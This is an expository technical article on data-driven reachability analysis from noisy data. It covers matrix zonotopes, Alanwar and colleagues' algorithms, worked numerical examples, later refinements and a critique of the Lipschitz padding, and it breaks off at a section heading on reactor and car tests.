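# Amr Alanwar and Matthias Althoff on data-driven reachability analysis from noisy data

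## What the method computes and who developed it

Reachability analysis is a control engineering technique for proving that a machine never enters a dangerous state. It computes the reachable set, which contains all states the machine can be in at a given time step, for every allowed initial state, input and disturbance. Engineers normally derive this set from a mathematical model of the machine. Data-driven reachability analysis is for cases where there is no such model, only noisy recordings of the machine's behavior. Amr Alanwar, Anne Koch, Frank Allgöwer and Karl Henrik Johansson developed one method for this problem. It builds partly on earlier work by Matthias Althoff, who has since pursued a different way to handle the lack of a model.

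### How a reachable set proves safety

Take a car that brakes hard in front of a wall. When the driver hits the brake, the car is within 1 metre of a mark on the road and travels at 19 to 21 metres per second, roughly 72 km/h. Depending on brakes, road and wind, it loses 6 to 8 metres per second of speed every second. After four seconds every such car has stopped. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which puts the stopping points between 21.6 and 37.75 metres past the mark. That interval is the reachable set of positions at four seconds. If the wall stands at 40 metres, the set and the wall do not overlap, so no allowed combination of speed, position and braking ends in a crash. (A braking car only moves forward, so it is enough to check the last moment. For most systems one has to check every step.)

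Test drives cannot give the same assurance. Althoff (2010) explains in *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* that simulated runs can prove a system unsafe, if one of them enters the unsafe set, but cannot prove it safe, because infinitely many other runs remain untried.

Algorithms can compute the exact reachable set only for a few special classes of system. For the rest, they compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the computation for the car returns 20 to 39 metres, the true set lies inside that interval and the wall lies outside it, so the car is proven safe. If it returns 20 to 42 metres, the wall lies inside the computed set, and the analysis cannot prove that the car is safe, even though it is. The excess size of the computed set is called conservatism, and much of the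 research in the field is about reducing it without greatly increasing computing time.

An under-approximation, which leaves out some reachable states, fails in a worse way because it can miss a collision. If the wall were moved to 36 metres and the computed set ran from 23.1 to 34.9 metres, the two would not overlap, yet the real car could roll on to 37.75 metres. An under-approximation can prove only that a system is unsafe, which it does if it touches the unsafe set.

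A method is sound if its computed set contains the true reachable set whenever the method's stated assumptions hold. For example, a correct proof that a car will stop before a wall 40 metres away may assume stronger braking than the car can manage on a wet day. If the brakes then manage only 5 metres per second per second, the car can travel 45 metres, and the proof doesn't apply.

### The system and its noise

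Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, describe a system that moves in discrete time steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and u(k) is the input, such as the pressure on the brake pedal. The function f is the unknown rule that turns the current state and input into the next state. The last term, w(k), is process noise, a disturbance that changes the state itself. The sensors may also add measurement noise, v(k), so that the recorded value is y(k) = x(k) + v(k).

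The two kinds of noise have different effects. A gust that slows the car by 0.3 metres per second leaves it slower at later steps too. A speedometer that reads 0.3 metres per second too low does not affect the motion, but it corrupts the data one would use to infer f. For both kinds, the method assumes a noise bound, which is a known set that contains every noise value, both in the recordings and in future operation. It assumes nothing about how probable the values in the set are.

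### Zonotopes

A computer needs a compact way to store a reachable set and push it forward one step. Alanwar and colleagues, like Althoff before them, use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, the generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }

The car's initial set is a zonotope. With the state written as (position, speed), its centre is (0, 20) and its generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The set is therefore a square that extends 1 metre in position and 1 metre per second in speed on either side of the centre.

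Moving this set forward by one second takes two operations. The first is a linear map, which multiplies the centre and every generator by a matrix. Without braking, the car's position increases by its speed, so (position, speed) becomes (position + speed, speed). The centre moves to (20, 20), the generator (1, 0) stays the same, and (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). The square becomes a parallelogram with corners (18, 19), (20, 19), (22, 21) and (20, 21), because the faster cars have travelled further.

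The other operation is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. For zonotopes, this means adding the centres and combining the two lists of generators. Steady braking for one second reduces the position by 3 to 4 metres and the speed by 6 to 8 metres per second, and a larger loss of distance accompanies a larger loss of speed. The zonotope for this change has centre (−3.5, −7) and a single generator (0.5, 1). The sum has centre (16.5, 13) and three generators, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). Plotted with position on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, it is a hexagon with corners (14, 11), (16, 11), (18, 13), (19, 15), (17, 15) and (15, 13). The smallest upright rectangle around the hexagon has twice its area, and the other half of the rectangle consists of states the car cannot be in, such as 19 metres along at only 11 metres per second.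 Process noise is added with another Minkowski sum.

Both operations are exact and take little computation even when the state has many components. A cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners but needs only 100 generators. Althoff computed 125 time steps for a 100-dimensional linear system in about two seconds on a single-core desktop computer of the time. The list of generators grows with each sum, so programs occasionally replace it with a shorter list that spans a slightly larger zonotope. This makes the result more conservative but keeps it sound.

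For a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) with known matrices A and B, the analysis requires only the two operations. The result covers only the sampled instants. Althoff's thesis treats continuous time, where the algorithm also encloses the motion between two instants by taking the convex hull of the sets at both ends and enlarging it to allow for curved paths.

### Why one fitted model gives no guarantee

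The example above assumed a braking range of 6 to 8. Suppose an engineer has to find the range from a single test, in which the car lost 7 metres per second in one second. The engineer also knows that wind and slope change the speed by at most 0.5 metres per second in any second. In the best single model, the brakes alone slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. Allowing for future wind, the engineer then analyses decelerations from 6.5 to 7.5 and gets stopping points between 23.1 and 34.9 metres.

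This is the dangerous under-approximation described earlier. The brakes alone may slow the car by only 6.5 metres per second each second, and a headwind may have added the other 0.5 during the test. With a tailwind, the same car slows by only 6 metres per second each second and can hit the wall at 36 metres. The engineer accounted for future noise but not for the noise already in the fitted number. Adding a statistical margin to the fit, such as two standard deviations, makes this error less likely but does not rule it out.

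Alanwar and colleagues keep all consistent models, meaning all models that could have produced the recorded data with noise inside the assumed bound, and carry the initial set forward through all of them at once. For the car, these are all brake values between 6.5 and 7.5. Future wind widens the range to 6 to 8 and gives stopping points from 21.6 to 37.75 metres, an interval that covers the real car whichever of these values its brake has. The interval is conservative. If the brake value is in fact 7, the car cannot reach the last 2.8 metres. For systems with several state components, a model is a pair of matrices rather than one number, and the set of models becomes a matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope built from matrices instead of vectors.

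Althoff and his co-authors keep one model and enlarge the uncertainty around it until the model's reachable outputs cover all the measurements, a property called reachset conformance. If ten brake tests gave losses between 6.6 and 7.3, a model with a braking loss of 7 and a disturbance of up to 0.4 would cover them all, but an eleventh test might give 6.1. Comparing the two approaches, Alanwar and colleagues object that conformance with the recorded data does not guarantee that the set will contain unseen measurements. Their own guarantee does extend to unseen behaviour, but only because they assume a noise bound that holds there too.

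### Authors and ancestors

Alanwar, Koch, Allgöwer and Johansson set out the first version of the method in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020), which was published in June 2021 in the proceedings of the third Conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control. Alanwar and Johansson were then at KTH in Stockholm, and Koch and Allgöwer were at the University of Stuttgart. The four also wrote a longer journal paper, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023, which adds tighter sets of models, a way to use prior knowledge about the system, and algorithms for measurement noise and for polynomial systems.

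Althoff is not an author of either paper, but in the journal paper Alanwar and colleagues cite his thesis for the definition of a matrix zonotope, for the five-dimensional linear system on which they test their algorithms, and for the treatment of linearisation error, the error from replacing a curved function with a straight one. Althoff took the test system from earlier work and changed its inputs, and he notes that a study of stability had already used the same set of matrices under the name "matrix hypercube". The main difference between the thesis and the paper is that in the thesis the user supplies the set of models as a matrix zonotope, stating which parameters are uncertain and by how much, while Alanwar and colleagues compute it from measurements.

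Alanwar took his doctorate under Althoff at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and then went to KTH to work with Johansson. Althoff is now Professor of Cyber Physical Systems at TUM, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Matthias Althoff*. Alanwar holds a professorship of the same name at TUM's Heilbronn campus, according to TUM's *Cyber-Physical Systems* page. TUM's profile of Alanwar, *Academic Career and Research Areas*, lists two papers with Althoff, both from 2023. They concern the related problem of set-based estimation, which uses sensor readings to enclose the present state of a system. Althoff is not a co-author of the listed papers on data-driven reachability.

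The idea of keeping every model that fits the data predates this work. In set-membership identification, which had a survey article by 1991, the engineer assumes only that the noise stays within a bound and keeps all parameter values compatible with the measurements. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020), in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, call these values the feasible parameter set and use it to bound the worst error of a model's long-range predictions. They note that most work in this tradition assumes the noise bound is known in advance. Alanwar and colleagues make the same assumption.

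A more recent line of research, data-driven control, uses a formula to describe all models consistent with the data, then designs a controller that works for all of them without selecting one. Koch and Allgöwer did research in this area before working with Alanwar. In 2020, with Julian Berberich, they used such a description to check from noisy data whether a system is dissipative, which means roughly that it can never release more energy than it initially held plus what it has since taken in. Alanwar and colleagues adapted that description to noise bounded by a zonotope, so that the set of models is a matrix zonotope. Others, including Alex Devonport and Murat Arcak, had already computed reachable sets from data, but with guarantees that hold only with some probability.

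## Computing the set for a linear system

Alanwar and colleagues give three algorithms for a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) with unknown matrices A and B. The algorithms differ in how many models they keep that are inconsistent with the data, in addition to the consistent ones. All three assume that the sensors record the state exactly, since measurement noise needs separate treatment.

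### Algorithm 1, step by step

1. Run the system one or more times and record the input and the state at every step. Each step gives one data point: a state, an input and the state that followed. Write the earlier states as the columns of a matrix X₋, the inputs as the columns of U₋ and the later states as the columns of X₊. With T data points, each matrix has T columns.
2. Fix the noise bound as a zonotope Z_w. The noise in the whole recording is then an unknown matrix with T columns, each taken from Z_w. All such matrices together form a matrix zonotope M_w, which has one generator for every pairing of a generator of Z_w with a data point.
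3. Stack X₋ on top of U₋ to form the data matrix Φ, and check that it has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others.
4. Compute the set of models M = (X₊ − M_w)Φ†. Here Φ† is the pseudoinverse of Φ, a matrix for which ΦΦ† is the identity.
5. Start with R(0), the set of initial states, and compute R(k+1) = M(R(k) × U(k)) + Z_w for each step. The product R(k) × U(k) pairs every state in R(k) with every allowed input.
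6. When R(k+1) has too many generators, reduce their number.

The rank condition in step 3 ensures that the recording separates the effects of the states from those of the inputs. Suppose a driver always presses the brake in proportion to the car's speed. The row of pedal positions is then a multiple of the row of speeds, and no amount of such data can show how much of the slowing comes from the brake and how much from air drag. A system with five state components and one input needs at least six data points. For noise-free data, a sufficiently varied input guarantees the rank in advance if the system is controllable (inputs can steer it to any state). With noisy data, one computes the rank from the recording.

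Passing the check does not guarantee a useful result. If pedal and speed are almost proportional, the pseudoinverse has very large entries, which multiply the noise. The method remains sound, but the set of models becomes too large to prove anything with.

### Why the result contains every reachable state

Let [A B] be the true model and W the noise that actually occurred during the recording. Then X₊ = [A B]Φ + W. Multiplying by Φ† from the right and rearranging gives [A B] = (X₊ − W)Φ†. If the noise bound holds, W belongs to M_w, so the true model belongs to M.

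The rest of the argument is by induction. R(0) contains the true initial state. If R(k) contains the true state at step k, then R(k+1) contains the true state at step k+1, because the true model is in M, the input is in U(k) and the new noise value is in Z_w. Reducing the number of generators only enlarges the set, so it still contains the true state.

This proof uses only one property of the pseudoinverse, ΦΦ† = I, so it also works for any other matrix with that property, called a right inverse of Φ. Alanwar and colleagues stated the result in that general form in the first version of the method.

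### An example with one state

Take the system x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k), with no input. The true value of a is 0.8 and the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction. An engineer knows the noise bound but not a, and has three data points, in which the states 1, 2 and 2 were followed by 0.85, 1.6 and 1.55, respectively.

The pseudoinverse of the row (1, 2, 2) is the column (1, 2, 2) divided by 9. The centre of the model set is therefore (1 × 0.85 + 2 × 1.6 + 2 × 1.55)/9 = 0.794, which is also the least-squares estimate of a. Noise of up to 0.1 in each reading can shift this estimate by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.056, so Algorithm 1 uses values of a from 0.739 to 0.850.

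Some of these values contradict the data. The first data point requires a to lie between 0.75 and 0.95, the second between 0.75 and 0.85, and the third between 0.725 and 0.825. Only values from 0.75 to 0.825 satisfy all three, so these are the models consistent with the data.

Now let the system start anywhere between 1 and 2 and take one step:

| Models used | Values of a | Next state |
|---|---|---|
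| True model | 0.8 | 0.700 to 1.700 |
| Consistent models, with interval arithmetic | 0.750 to 0.825 | 0.650 to 1.750 |
| Matrix zonotope, with Algorithm 1 | 0.739 to 0.850 | 0.583 to 1.800 |

Interval arithmetic here means multiplying the smallest a by the smallest state and the largest a by the largest state, then allowing for the noise. If states above 1.78 are unsafe, the system is safe, but Algorithm 1 cannot prove it because its set extends to 1.8. The set computed from the consistent models does prove it, because it contains no states above 1.78.

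The lower end of the last row is below any value the model set can produce. The smallest a times the smallest state, minus the noise, is 0.739 − 0.1 = 0.639, but Algorithm 1 returns 0.583. The model can be written as 0.794 + 0.056β and the state as 1.5 + 0.5α, with α and β between −1 and 1, so their product contains the term 0.028βα. A zonotope cannot represent a product of two factors, so the algorithm replaces βα with a new factor that can take any value between −1 and 1. The true product is smallest when α and β are both −1, which makes βα equal to +1. The new factor can still be −1 there, which lowers the result by 0.056.

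The 2023 paper nevertheless describes this multiplication as exact in a remark. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (Xie, Raimondo and colleagues, 2026) correctly treats it as an over-approximation, for the reason just given. The error does not affect soundness, but both the impossible models and the multiplication make Algorithm 1 conservative.

### Removing the impossible models

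In the example, a equals 0.85 only if the noise was −0.1 at all three data points. Without that noise, the readings would have been 0.95, 1.7 and 1.65. No single value of a produces all three, since the first requires a = 0.95 and the third a = 0.825. The pseudoinverse averages such contradictory readings into one value of a.

Algorithm 2 excludes noise matrices W for which no model fits, using a condition on the kernel of Φ, the set of all vectors z for which Φz = 0. If some model M fits the noise-free readings exactly, then X₊ − W = MΦ, so (X₊ − W)z = MΦz = 0 for every z in the kernel. Conversely, if (X₊ − W)z = 0 for every such z, some model fits. It is enough to check vectors that span the kernel.

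In the example, (0, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 0) span the null space. The first vector gives the condition that the second and third noise-free readings are equal, because both steps start from 2. The other gives the condition that the second noise-free reading is twice the first. If the noise values are written as 0.1β₁, 0.1β₂ and 0.1β₃, these conditions become β₂ − β₃ = 0.5 and 2β₁ − β₂ = 1, which narrow the range of a to exactly 0.75 to 0.825.

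A constrained matrix zonotope is a matrix zonotope whose factors must also satisfy linear equations. Alanwar and colleagues introduced it because no existing kind of zonotope could represent the set of consistent models exactly. The containment proof still applies because the noise that actually occurred satisfies the equations, so the true model stays in the set.

Multiplying the constrained set by a set of states still gives an over-approximation. Algorithm 2 keeps the equations, but it solves a series of small optimisation problems to find how far each original factor can range, then again replaces products of factors with new factors. In the example it returns 0.600 to 1.763, which is wider than the interval result but still enough to prove that the system stays below 1.78.

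Algorithm 3 adds side information, which is any prior knowledge about A and B that can be written as |Q[A B] − Y| ≤ R, entry by entry. In the simplest case, Q is the identity, and each entry of the model must lie within a given distance of a known value. The algorithm turns these limits into further equations on the factors. For example, if the engineer knew from physics that a is within 0.05 of 0.82, the consistent range would shrink to 0.77 to 0.825. False side information can exclude the true model and void the guarantee.

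### When the noise bound is wrong

If the engineer claims that the noise never exceeds 0.02 when the true limit is 0.1, Algorithm 1 uses values of a from 0.783 to 0.806 and returns a range of 0.752 to 1.631 for the next state. But the real system can reach anything from 0.7 to 1.7. If states above 1.65 were unsafe, the engineer would appear to have proved an unsafe system safe. The algorithm gives no warning, and the smaller set looks like a better result.

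This error does show up in the set of consistent models, which is empty. With noise of at most 0.02, the first data point requires a to be at least 0.83 and the third requires it to be at most 0.785. In Algorithm 2, the same contradiction appears as the equation β₂ − β₃ = 2.5, which has no solution because β₂ and β₃ lie between −1 and 1 and so differ by at most 2.

However, a non-empty set does not show that the bound is right. If the engineer claims a bound of 0.06, values of a from 0.79 to 0.805 fit all three data points. The interval result for the next state is then 0.73 to 1.67, which still misses reachable states at both ends. The noise in this recording happened to stay within 0.05, so every claimed bound of 0.05 or more passes the test. The test also requires more data points than Φ has rows. With only one data point in the example, some value of a fits whatever bound the engineer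 claims.

### The five-dimensional experiment

Alanwar and colleagues compared the three algorithms on the five-dimensional system from Althoff's thesis, sampled every 0.05 seconds. Three simulated runs of ten steps each gave 30 data points. Each component of the initial state was between 0.9 and 1.1, and the single input was between 9.75 and 10.25. For Algorithm 3, they also specified that 16 of the 25 entries of A are at most 0.001 in absolute value, because the system consists of two separate pairs of components and a fifth component on its own.

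All the computed sets contained the true reachable sets. Algorithm 1 gave the largest and Algorithm 3 the smallest. The differences in computing time were much greater:

| Method | Time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Known model | 0.00012 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.00014 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.208 |
| Algorithm 3 | 0.325 |

Algorithm 1 therefore took about 8 milliseconds, hardly longer than the calculation with a known model, while Algorithm 2 took about 12 seconds, over a thousand times as long as Algorithm 1. That is acceptable for a check done once offline, but too slow for a controller that must repeat the calculation many times a second.

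The noise in this test was unusually easy to handle. Its zonotope had a single generator, with 0.005 in every component, so the noise always shifted all five components by the same amount. Subtracting one component from another removes such noise, so the data determine every difference between the rows of [A B]. Only six numbers remain uncertain, whereas noise that acts on each component independently leaves all 30 uncertain.

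The same experiment included N4SID, a standard algorithm that fits one linear model to recorded data. With a margin of two standard deviations around the fitted model, N4SID led to much larger reachable sets than Algorithm 1, even though it provides no guarantee. The evidence is a plot for one system, and part of the gap may come from the noise bound used in Algorithm 1, which specifies that all components of the noise move together.

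### Controlling the number of generators

With a known model, the number of generators grows by a fixed amount per step. With a set of models it multiplies, because every generator of the model set combines with every generator of the state set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the formula

g(k+1) = (1 + m)(g(k) + p) + m + q

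where g(k) is the number of generators of the state set at step k, and m, p and q are the numbers for the model set, the input set and the noise set. In the five-dimensional experiment m is 30, and p and q are both 1. The initial 5 generators become 217 after one step, 6,789 after two and more than 200 million after five. Step 6 of the procedure is therefore unavoidable.

A common reduction method, introduced by Antoine Girard, keeps the longest generators and encloses the rest in a box aligned with the coordinate axes. The box fits poorly when the discarded generators run diagonally. Xie and Alanwar rotate the coordinates to line up with the discarded generators, reduce the set, and then rotate back. The result contains the original set for any choice of rotation.

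In one example, a single step with ordinary reduction gave a set of volume 1,438, and rotating before reducing cut this to 5.88, a factor of 244. The gain depends on the noise having some preferred direction, and no theorem guarantees that a given rotation will help. In another test, two simple rules for choosing the rotation took 5 and 13 milliseconds and did as well as a numerical search that took 113 seconds. The resulting volume was still about 7.3 times that of the set computed from the true model, measured in three of the five dimensions.

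### Better multiplication and cheaper constraints

Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, remove the multiplication error. They use constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can contain products and powers of factors, so a term such as βα stays unchanged. These sets can also be nonconvex, with dents or curved inner edges that a zonotope would have to fill in. In the scalar example, exact multiplication with the consistent models gives 0.65 to 1.75, the same as interval arithmetic. This is still wider than the true set because *a* remains uncertain. Zhang and colleagues therefore use "exact" only for the set operations.

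Xie, Fawzy and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory*, look for a compromise between Algorithms 1 and 2. They solve the equations of the constrained set once, find the ranges of the remaining free factors, and use those ranges to build an ordinary matrix zonotope, which they call a nullspace matrix zonotope. In the scalar example, the two equations leave one free factor. The new matrix zonotope has centre 0.7875 and one generator of 0.0375, so it covers exactly the consistent range from 0.75 to 0.825. One step with ordinary zonotope multiplication gives 0.613 to 1.75, which is tighter than Algorithm 2's result. In higher dimensions, the new set may include some inconsistent models.

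In two tests on the five-dimensional system, computing the reachable set at step five took 146 and 344 seconds with the constrained set, but 0.0035 and 0.0048 seconds with the nullspace version, which is about 42,000 and 72,000 times faster. Exact multiplication took 5.3 and 96 seconds. The nullspace version was also faster than Algorithm 1, because it has fewer generators. When the noise has one generator, the model set needs only as many generators as there are states and inputs together, which is six for this system regardless of the recording's length.

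The nullspace sets were slightly larger than Algorithm 2's when the program could keep many generators, and smaller when it had to discard more of them. A further test used a system that switches between two linear rules and settles down. The nullspace sets also settled, but the reachable sets computed from Algorithm 1's model set grew without limit.

### Collecting better data

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues use perturbation theory to explain how the recorded data affect the size of the model set. They bound how far noise can rotate the main directions of a model matrix. For the same noise, this bound falls as the recorded states and inputs get larger, and their computed reachable sets shrank with it. Similarly, in the scalar example, doubling all the recorded states while the noise stays at 0.1 halves the width of the model set. However, larger movements may be unsafe on a real machine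 or take it outside the range where a linear model is valid.

The method in the input-design paper chooses each input during recording so that the next data point adds the most information about poorly known directions. It also replaces the pseudoinverse with a right inverse whose rows have the smallest total length, which shortens the generators of the model set. Xie and colleagues tested both changes on a five-dimensional system with three inputs, 60 data points and independent noise of up to 0.005 in each component.

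With random inputs and the pseudoinverse, the volume after six steps was 64 times that of the set computed from the true model. Designed inputs reduced this to 42 times, and the new right inverse to 17 times. In five dimensions, a factor of 64 in volume corresponds to a set about 2.3 times as wide in each direction, and a factor of 17 to one about 1.8 times as wide.

In the scalar example, one right inverse with the smallest total length gives no weight to the reading that started from 1 and averages the two that started from 2. It gives values of a from 0.7375 to 0.8375 and a highest next state of 1.775, which is just low enough to prove safety without any constraints. But 0.7375 is below the 0.739 that the pseudoinverse gave, so the new model set does not lie inside the old one. Xie and colleagues argue in their main theorem that shorter generators lead to a reachable set contained in the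 earlier one, but this does not follow in general. The evidence for their method is the measured volumes.

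## Handling measurement noise and nonlinear systems

The linear algorithms work only if the sensors record the state exactly and the next state is a linear function of the current state and input. Alanwar and colleagues give other procedures for noisy sensors, polynomial systems, and smooth systems of unknown form. Each procedure needs an extra assumption, and users can check only some of these assumptions.

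### Measurement noise

A sensor error affects a data point twice, once in the reading before the step and once in the reading after it. Let Y₋ and Y₊ hold these readings and V₋ and V₊ their unknown errors. Substituting x = y − v into the system equation gives

Y₊ − (V₊ − AV₋) − W = AY₋ + BU₋

If a known matrix zonotope M_o contains V₊ − AV₋, Algorithm 1 needs only one more subtraction. The set of models becomes (Y₊ − M_o − M_w)Φ†, where Φ now stacks Y₋ on top of U₋, and the same containment proof applies. The version with constraints works the same way.

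M_o is difficult to find because it depends on A, which is unknown. A sensor's data sheet may give bounds on V₊ and V₋, but not on AV₋. Alanwar and colleagues built M_o from the true A in their test, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how a user would find the bound.

A rough limit on A is enough. For example, a one-state system might follow x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) without process noise, with a sensor whose errors are at most 0.1. The only recorded step goes from 1 to 0.8, but the sensor reads 1.1 and 0.7. If the coefficient a is known only to lie between −1 and 1, then v₊ − av₋ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a must lie between 0.455 and 0.818. If the system starts between 1 and 2, the computed next state lies between 0.27 and 1.64, which covers the true range of 0.8 to 1.6.

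In this case the data can even supply the limit. The difference 0.7 − 1.1a equals v₊ − av₋, so its size is at most 0.1 + 0.1|a|, and only values of a from 0.5 to 0.8 satisfy that. With several state components, a similar inequality holds for each row of A. It becomes linear once the signs of the entries are fixed, so a computer can solve it for one sign pattern at a time (32 patterns per row for five states). This gives a finite limit only if the recorded states are varied and large enough compared with the errors. Alanwar and colleagues do not take this route. They offer a simpler procedure, Algorithm 4, which needs only the bounds on v and w:

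1. Fit a single model to the readings by least squares.
2. For each data point, compute the residual, which is the measured next state minus the model's prediction.
3. Form a box from the smallest and largest residual in each component, and enlarge it by the bounds on process and measurement noise.
4. At each time step, enlarge the current set by the measurement noise bound, apply the fitted model, and add the box and the process noise.

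The box covers the errors in the recording, but later errors may be larger. Alanwar and colleagues state that the result is guaranteed only if the data contain the extreme values of the combined error from the wrong model and from Av. A user cannot check this, because both parts of that error depend on the true model.

The single reading above shows how Algorithm 4 can fail. The fitted value of a is 0.7/1.1 = 0.636, the residual is zero, and the box extends 0.1 either way. For initial states from 1 to 2, the algorithm returns 0.47 to 1.44, although the state can reach 1.6. The recording covered only a state near 1, and the error in the fitted model has twice the effect at 2. Algorithm 1 and its extension with M_o can safely predict beyond the recorded states because their model sets contain the true model.

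On the five-dimensional system, with measurement noise of 0.002 in every component, Algorithm 4 gave smaller reachable sets than the two guaranteed versions, and its sets still contained the true ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one simulated system, and Algorithm 4 does not guarantee that its sets contain the true ones.

### Polynomial systems

Air drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a linear model of a fast car is wrong even with perfect sensors. However, an engineer may know which terms can appear in the equations without knowing their coefficients. Such a system has the form

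x(k+1) = Θh(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where h is a list of monomials, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁u₂, and Θ is a matrix of unknown coefficients. The coefficients still enter linearly, so Algorithm 5 estimates them almost exactly as Algorithm 1 estimates A and B. It evaluates the monomials at every data point, writes the results as the columns of a matrix Ω, and computes the set of coefficients (X₊ − M_w)Ω†. The matrix Ω must have full row rank, which the user can check.

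Moving the set forward is harder because the square of a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. Algorithm 5 encloses the current set in an axis-aligned box, finds the range of each monomial by interval arithmetic, multiplies these ranges by the set of coefficients and adds the noise. This is sound but can be very conservative. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x² is too, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x², while the true range is 0 to 0.25.

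The extra assumption is that h contains every monomial in the true equations. If a limit on their degree is known, h can include all monomials up to that degree, but the number of monomials grows quickly. Five states and one input give 84 monomials up to degree three, so the rank condition requires at least 84 data points. If h lacks a monomial, the set of coefficients consistent with the data may be empty, which reveals the mistake. But the missing term may also be too small to notice in the recorded data and matter later, when the state is larger.

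Alanwar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system with two states and two inputs:

x₁(k+1) = 0.7x₁ + u₁ + 0.32x₁²

x₂(k+1) = 0.09x₁ + 0.32u₂x₁ + 0.4x₂²

The data consisted of 140 points from 20 runs of seven steps, with noise of at most 0.00007. Algorithm 5 took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a standard method that uses the system's equations. The version with constraints took 14 seconds, and the version with side information took 17. The standard method also returns an over-approximation, so a data-driven set that leaves out part of it may still contain every reachable state. The comparison therefore cannot directly confirm containment, and the evidence for soundness is the proof.

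Zhang and colleagues avoid the interval arithmetic by extending their exact multiplication to monomials. In the example above, x can be written as 0.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. Then x − x² equals 0.25 − 0.25α², which gives the correct range. Their method still needs the list of monomials and the noise bound. The expressions also grow at every step, so the program has to simplify them. This simplification is the only part of the propagation that enlarges the sets.

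### Smooth systems of unknown form

If the engineer does not know the form of the equations, data alone do not constrain how the system behaves at states between the recorded ones. Algorithm 6 therefore assumes a limit on how fast the function f can change. This limit, the Lipschitz constant L, satisfies ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all relevant z and z′, where z and z′ each combine a state and an input. If L is 2, for example, moving z by 0.1 changes the next state by at most 0.2.

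The algorithm also needs the covering radius d, the largest distance from any relevant point to the nearest data point. The relevant points are all combinations of state and input that can occur during the period under analysis. Each time step then has four parts:

1. Fit a linear model with a constant term to all the data by least squares, centred on the middle of the current state and input sets.
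2. Form a box from the smallest and largest residuals, and enlarge it by the noise bound. The box covers the error of the linear model at the data points.
3. Add padding, based on L and d, for the points between the data.
4. Apply the linear model to the current set, then add the box, the padding and the process noise.

This is circular, because the relevant points include the reachable states the algorithm is supposed to find. Alanwar and colleagues note that any larger region also works. An engineer can choose a large region, determine L and d for it, run the algorithm and check that the computed sets stay inside.

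A computer can check d for a given region and recording, but a small d takes a lot of data. Five evenly spaced points cover a unit interval with d = 0.1, while a regular grid with the same d in four dimensions, such as two states and two inputs, has 10,000 points. Data cannot establish L, since f might have a steep bump between two recorded points, so L has to come from physics or another source.

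For evenly spread data, Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating L as the steepest slope between any two data points, and d as the largest distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour. Without noise, the steepest observed slope cannot exceed the true L, so any error makes this estimate too small, which is unsafe. The estimate of d can also be too small, for example if the data points lie in tight clusters with large gaps between them.

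### Is the padding large enough?

In their 2021 conference paper, Alanwar and colleagues pad each component by Ld in both directions. In the March 2023 version of the longer paper, they pad by Ld/2, although the inequality in their proof still gives Ld.

A small counterexample, which is not from either paper, shows that half is not enough. Take the system x(k+1) = (2/π)cos(πx(k)/2) without noise or input, and let it start anywhere between −1 and 1. The steepest slope of this function is 1, so L = 1. The two data points are at −1 and 1, where the function is zero. The point farthest from both is 0, so d = 1. The fitted line is zero everywhere and the residuals are zero, which leaves only the padding:

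| Padding | Computed next state | Contains the true range, 0 to 0.637? |
|---|---|---|
| Ld/2, as printed in 2023 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No |
| Ld, as printed in 2021 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Either rule, with L estimated from the data | 0 only | No |

The estimate of L is zero because the function has the same value at both data points. The estimate of d is 2, the distance between them. The factor of one half may come from the one-dimensional case, where the covering radius of evenly spaced points is half their spacing. In more dimensions, half the spacing is too small because the centre of a grid cell is farther from the nearest grid point than the middle of an edge is.

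The proof has another gap, which also affects the larger padding. It compares f at a general point z with f at the nearest data point zᵢ, but evaluates the linear prediction only at zᵢ. The algorithm uses the prediction at z, which can differ by up to ‖G‖d, where G is the matrix of fitted slopes. This difference doesn't matter if zᵢ lies inside the current set of states and inputs, because the algorithm then also includes the prediction at zᵢ. If zᵢ lies outside, even a padding of Ld can be too small.

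For example, let f(x) = 1 + |x − 1|, with data points at 1 and 2 and an initial state of exactly 0. Both L and d are 1. The fitted line passes through (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it predicts 0, and padding by Ld gives the interval from −1 to 1. The true next state is 2, which is outside that interval. Padding by (L + ‖G‖)d is enough in general, and here it gives −2 to 2. The method assumes a smooth function, but rounding off the corner at 1 hardly changes these numbers.

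In *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025) again derive Ld in a proof but print Ld/2 in the algorithm. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues mention no correction in the instructions published with their code. A user who wants the guarantee should apply the larger padding, Ld, with values of L and d that are known to be high enough.

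### Tests on a chemical reactor and a small car

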